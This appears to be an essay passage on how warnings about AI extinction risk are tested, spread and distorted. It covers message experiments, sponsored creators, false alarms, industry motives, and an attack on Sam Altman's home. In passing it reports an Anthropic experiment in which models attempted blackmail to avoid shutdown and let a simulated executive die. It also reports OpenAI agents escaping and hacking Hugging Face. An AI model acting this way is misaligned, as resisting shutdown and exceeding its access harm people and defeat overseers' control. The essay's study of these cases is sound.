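In one large experiment, the messenger hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered belief that AI would help the environment by 30 points when it came from a journalist and by 28 when it came from a scientist.

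The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. It also lowered people's intention to use AI by about 9 points but didn't clearly change their preference for AI-enabled appliances. As in the climate experiment described at the start, people's beliefs changed more easily than what they wanted to do about them.

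Scientists and journalists are both outsiders reporting on a topic, though, and a bigger contrast between messengers might matter more. The polling firm Engagious found signs of this in July and August 2026, when it tested scripts about AI on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", people turn a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listen, then discuss what they heard.

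Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

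The finding is plausible because a real incident provides some of the precedent that extinction warnings lack. But focus groups are small, and the firm didn't randomly assign people to the scripts. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an ineffective claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or the two to three weeks of AI news between the rounds, could have contributed to the result.

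Engagious recommends combining themes. Its preferred script starts with present problems such as jobs and data centers, then covers the Hugging Face attack, possible catastrophes, and proposed rules, in that order. People could respond better to extinction as part of this script than they do when it appears on its own in a best–worst test. However, the firm was hardly neutral, since it called the optimistic case for AI the "opposition script", and it found that script weak.

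Specific proposals did better than general ones. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but were more willing to accept particular measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

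In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that is true of voters in general, campaigners could win support for safety rules without first convincing people that AI might kill everyone. But people can easily support a rule when they hear little about its drawbacks. Engagious also didn't compare scripts with and without a proposed solution, so its results don't show whether solutions made people take the danger more seriously, as research on efficacy in health campaigns might suggest.

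Comparing liberals with conservatives also doesn't show what happens when one party adopts a warning. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and tell one randomly chosen group that Democrats support it, another that Republicans do, and a third that both do. If Republicans rejected the warning only in the group told that Democrats support it, this would be direct evidence that party labels can divide opinion about AI.

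### What each study measured

None of these results shows how many people would pass a message on. The table lists what each study measured instead and whether it compared people randomly assigned to different messages.

| Study | Kind of outcome | Measure | Randomly assigned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, search data | Attention | Google searches | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, best–worst test | Preference | Best and worst of four messages | No, but each person saw random sets |
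| Social Change Lab | Action, partly as a stated intention | Willingness to act, signing a petition | Yes |
| Stories about victims | Belief | Concern about AI risks | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | Belief | Views of AI before and after reading | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Belief | Estimated probability of existential risk | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Belief | Ratings of existential and present harms | Yes |
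| Brodeur and colleagues | Belief and preference | Views on the environment, regulation and products | Yes |
| Engagious | Preference | Reactions to scripts and discussion | No |

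## What can go wrong when a warning about AI is made to spread?

The message tests don't address the practical problem of getting people to see the message. Some AI safety groups have paid online creators who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. But a warning that spreads this widely can become inaccurate as it spreads, and it can do harm even if it stays accurate.

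### What a title leaves out

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and says the video then got 10 million views.

The new title had some basis. In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment, simulated with fictional people, in which several leading models attempted blackmail in most trials. In another version, most of the models were willing to cancel a call for emergency help and let an executive die. But the title leaves out that Anthropic had designed the scenarios to give the models few other options, admitted that the second was even less realistic than the first, and said it had not seen such behavior in real use.

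Forecasts lose their conditions in the same way. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that companies will build superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that they will then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. The chance of extinction by this route is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

A video that takes the first two steps for granted raises this to 50%, and a title like "AI will kill us all" raises it to 100%. This can happen without anyone lying if each person shortens what the last one said, as in the triclosan chains.

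A warning may not have to be crude to spread. Campaigners can argue that a careful video with 80 viewers informs almost nobody, and that a crude one may lead people to something better, but Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon included a probability and still spread widely. Stating uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, in which adding a numerical range to a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust only slightly. Those were dry statistics, and nobody has shown that the same holds for warnings about the end of the world, but campaigners have little evidence for leaving the number out for fear of sounding unsure.

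### Who paid the creators

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. It has funded 30 projects by creators and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Its application page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, describes AI companies as "recklessly racing", so applicants know what the funder thinks. Another program, the Frame Fellowship, chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first round in early 2026, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. For eight weeks, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

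These groups talk openly about the payments. Hank Green made the *SciShow* episode as a paid post with ControlAI. He says he takes the other views seriously but leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". The Philadelphia Inquirer identifies the sponsors but doesn't report what labels viewers saw on each video. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, but its standard label doesn't identify the sponsor or its goals.

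If a creator would make a video for money whether or not the danger was real, the video is weak evidence of danger, like the filter seller's warning about the reservoir. This is true even if the sponsor is sincere.

The other side pays creators too. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a group that promotes the American AI industry, had sent creators sample messages about the threat from China. One began "I just learned that China is trying really hard" to beat the United States, and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says the group has ties to a political fund backed by major figures in the technology industry. WIRED adds that many influencers don't always disclose who is funding them. A script that has creators pretend they "just learned" something is worse than a grant that lets them decide what to say, but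 viewers may have trouble telling the two apart.

### When nothing happens

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms, so researchers can check whether repeated false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the country from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But they had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous in ways they couldn't measure.

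Survey results are less worrying. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto reported that, among 4,162 people in the southeastern states, a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses about the false-alarm rate didn't correlate with the true rate. People can't lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. Those who do notice may react differently. In a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, people who perceived more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a warning.

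In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. Over many simulated winter nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it had produced many more false alarms, but a slightly lower false alarm rate made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing along with the advice improved their compliance and their decisions.

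So there probably is a "cry wolf" effect, but it is moderate and may be weaker still outside the laboratory. It's harder to say what this means for extinction warnings. Tornado warnings sometimes come true, which reminds people why the warnings are issued. People can never learn to trust extinction warnings that way, because nobody would survive to see one come true. Every past extinction warning has necessarily failed to come true, and would have even if some of the dangers had been real.

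When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener thinks a researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is as likely to be right as a skeptic who gives no chance. If ten years pass safely, the listener's confidence in the researcher should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because the researcher also thought this outcome was 90% likely. If the researcher had put the chance of extinction at 90%, the listener's confidence should fall to about 9%. When a campaign leaves out the probability, a safe decade can therefore discredit a forecast that it would otherwise have barely affected.

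Real listeners may be less forgiving. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Skeptics still bring this up, although waiting and looking for misuse is roughly what one would want a company to do. Successful precautions can also make a warning look false. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the "Y2K" date bug before 2000, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

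By the rule from the reservoir example, a risk with no second chance justifies many false alarms if the precaution is inexpensive. But a long halt to AI development would be expensive, and a false alarm may also make people pay less attention to the next warning. Campaigners can limit that loss of attention by also predicting smaller events that people can check. Someone who had warned in 2025 that AI agents would break out of test environments would have gained credibility in the summer of 2026, when this happened without any deaths.

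### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies have a better tactic, which is to call their own future products extremely dangerous. This draws attention away from discrimination and deepfakes and suggests that only these companies can handle the technology. A related charge is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful.

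Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed one. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

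The charge is partly right. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. But we can't tell from the timing why executives spoke, and Kayser-Bril presents the motive as a likely guess. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign the March letter. In 2024, a year after the warnings became prominent, the European Union passed the AI Act, which has rules on discrimination and deepfakes. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms.

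The theory also doesn't easily explain how the industry now spends its money. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump have backed political groups that attack AI safety campaigners as "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. Companies would be unlikely to pay to discredit talk of extinction if they profited from it. One company might still profit at the others' expense, and the same groups say regulation would favor Anthropic.

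Many of the people giving the warnings don't work for AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later backed down. But the AI safety movement still has ties to AI companies. Two of its most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and Kokotajlo sees a "real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies".

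A speaker's self-interest affects how much their word counts as evidence, but not how real the danger is. Anyone who dismisses an executive's warning as marketing should be just as quick to dismiss an executive's reassurance, since a company can profit from either. People can instead judge the danger by the arguments and the incidents, which they can assess without knowing who benefits.

### Despair and violence

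At about 3:30 in the morning on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas soon afterward at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that the man traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying a document he had written that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. His writings warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in Rodriguez's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder.

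Investigators therefore have evidence that fear of extinction was part of the motive, but as of July no court had ruled on the question. The suspect's lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a preliminary hearing was due on August 19. The judge who kept him in jail in May called him a danger to the public but said he might be "seriously mentally ill", as Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports. The federal prosecutor said in writing that the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Rodriguez quotes a version without that condition, possibly from spoken remarks.

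OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The accused had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Joining the forum shows that he was interested in the subject, but not that the forum made him violent. Psychosis and a sincere fear of extinction could both have played a part.

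Threats against AI companies go well beyond this case. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a surge of violent rhetoric and several police responses to threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Extinction is only one of the grievances, and the Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, finds that much of the anger at AI is about jobs, electricity rates and the concentration of wealth. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) also blame the industry's enthusiasts, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

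Tens of millions of Americans think AI will probably end humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But if a message reaches 100 million people and pushes one in ten million toward violence, that is ten people. This risk is a reason for campaigners to condemn violence, as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute did, and to avoid calling individual employees murderers. It is a weaker reason to stop warning the public, since the same argument would rule out warnings about any deadly product with an identifiable maker.

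Despair is probably much more common than violence, though the best figures are about climate change. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. In it, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of the warming itself, and some distress is a reasonable response to a real danger. Telling people what they can do may help, if the research on health campaigns also applies to AI, but an honest campaigner can't promise individuals much influence over superintelligence.

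### Extinction first, familiar harms first, or one party first

The best argument for leading with extinction is that no other danger justifies the strongest remedies. Age limits for chatbots and payments to laid-off workers would not stop a company from building superintelligence. A treaty might, but few people would accept its drawbacks just to protect jobs. Blunt warnings can also hold people's attention in conversation. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. They may be curious without agreeing, and they can ask questions, which viewers of a short video can't. Still, ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that the approach can work on people who have the time to listen and the power to act.

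Message tests support starting with jobs or children. Campaigners who do so are also less likely to raise a false alarm, because people can already see some of the harm. And they can find more allies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points out that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders recently endorsed the same declaration of AI priorities, although such allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears. Rules that they all support, such as independent testing, could also reduce the larger danger. But lawmakers may fix only the problem people complained about and leave the larger danger unaddressed.

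It can also be dishonest to choose a warning for its appeal. Someone who worries mainly about extinction but talks in public only about jobs is hiding their real reason, and listeners who find out may feel tricked and wonder what else the campaign is hiding. The usual defense is that everyone starts with what the audience cares about. A doctor may tell a smoker about the cost of cigarettes first, but the doctor still goes on to mention cancer. Leading with a lesser concern seems fair if the campaigner really holds it, describes it accurately, and says openly that there is a bigger one. Engagious's preferred script comes close to meeting these conditions because it does get to catastrophe. A campaign for job protections doesn't come close if the people running it care about little besides extinction and never mention it.

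A warning that fits one party's existing fears spreads readily among its supporters, but the other party may come to see the issue as belonging to its opponents, as happened with climate change, and abandon the policy when it wins power. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, says money from the opposing camps has already polarized the field. Courting one party makes most sense when that party can pass laws by itself. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress throughout 2026, while most AI safety advocates lean left, so a campaigner could reasonably have put most effort into persuading conservatives.

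Much depends on whether a speaker courts a political side by appealing to its concerns or by attacking its opponents. A religious conservative who tells a conservative audience that superintelligence threatens work, family and faith is giving reasons they share, and someone else can still make a different case to union members the next day. An atheist who gives the same speech while privately looking forward to the end of religion is being dishonest about sharing the audience's concern for faith. A speaker of any faith who says that the other party *wants* the machines to win will probably get more shares but lose half the votes for a treaty.
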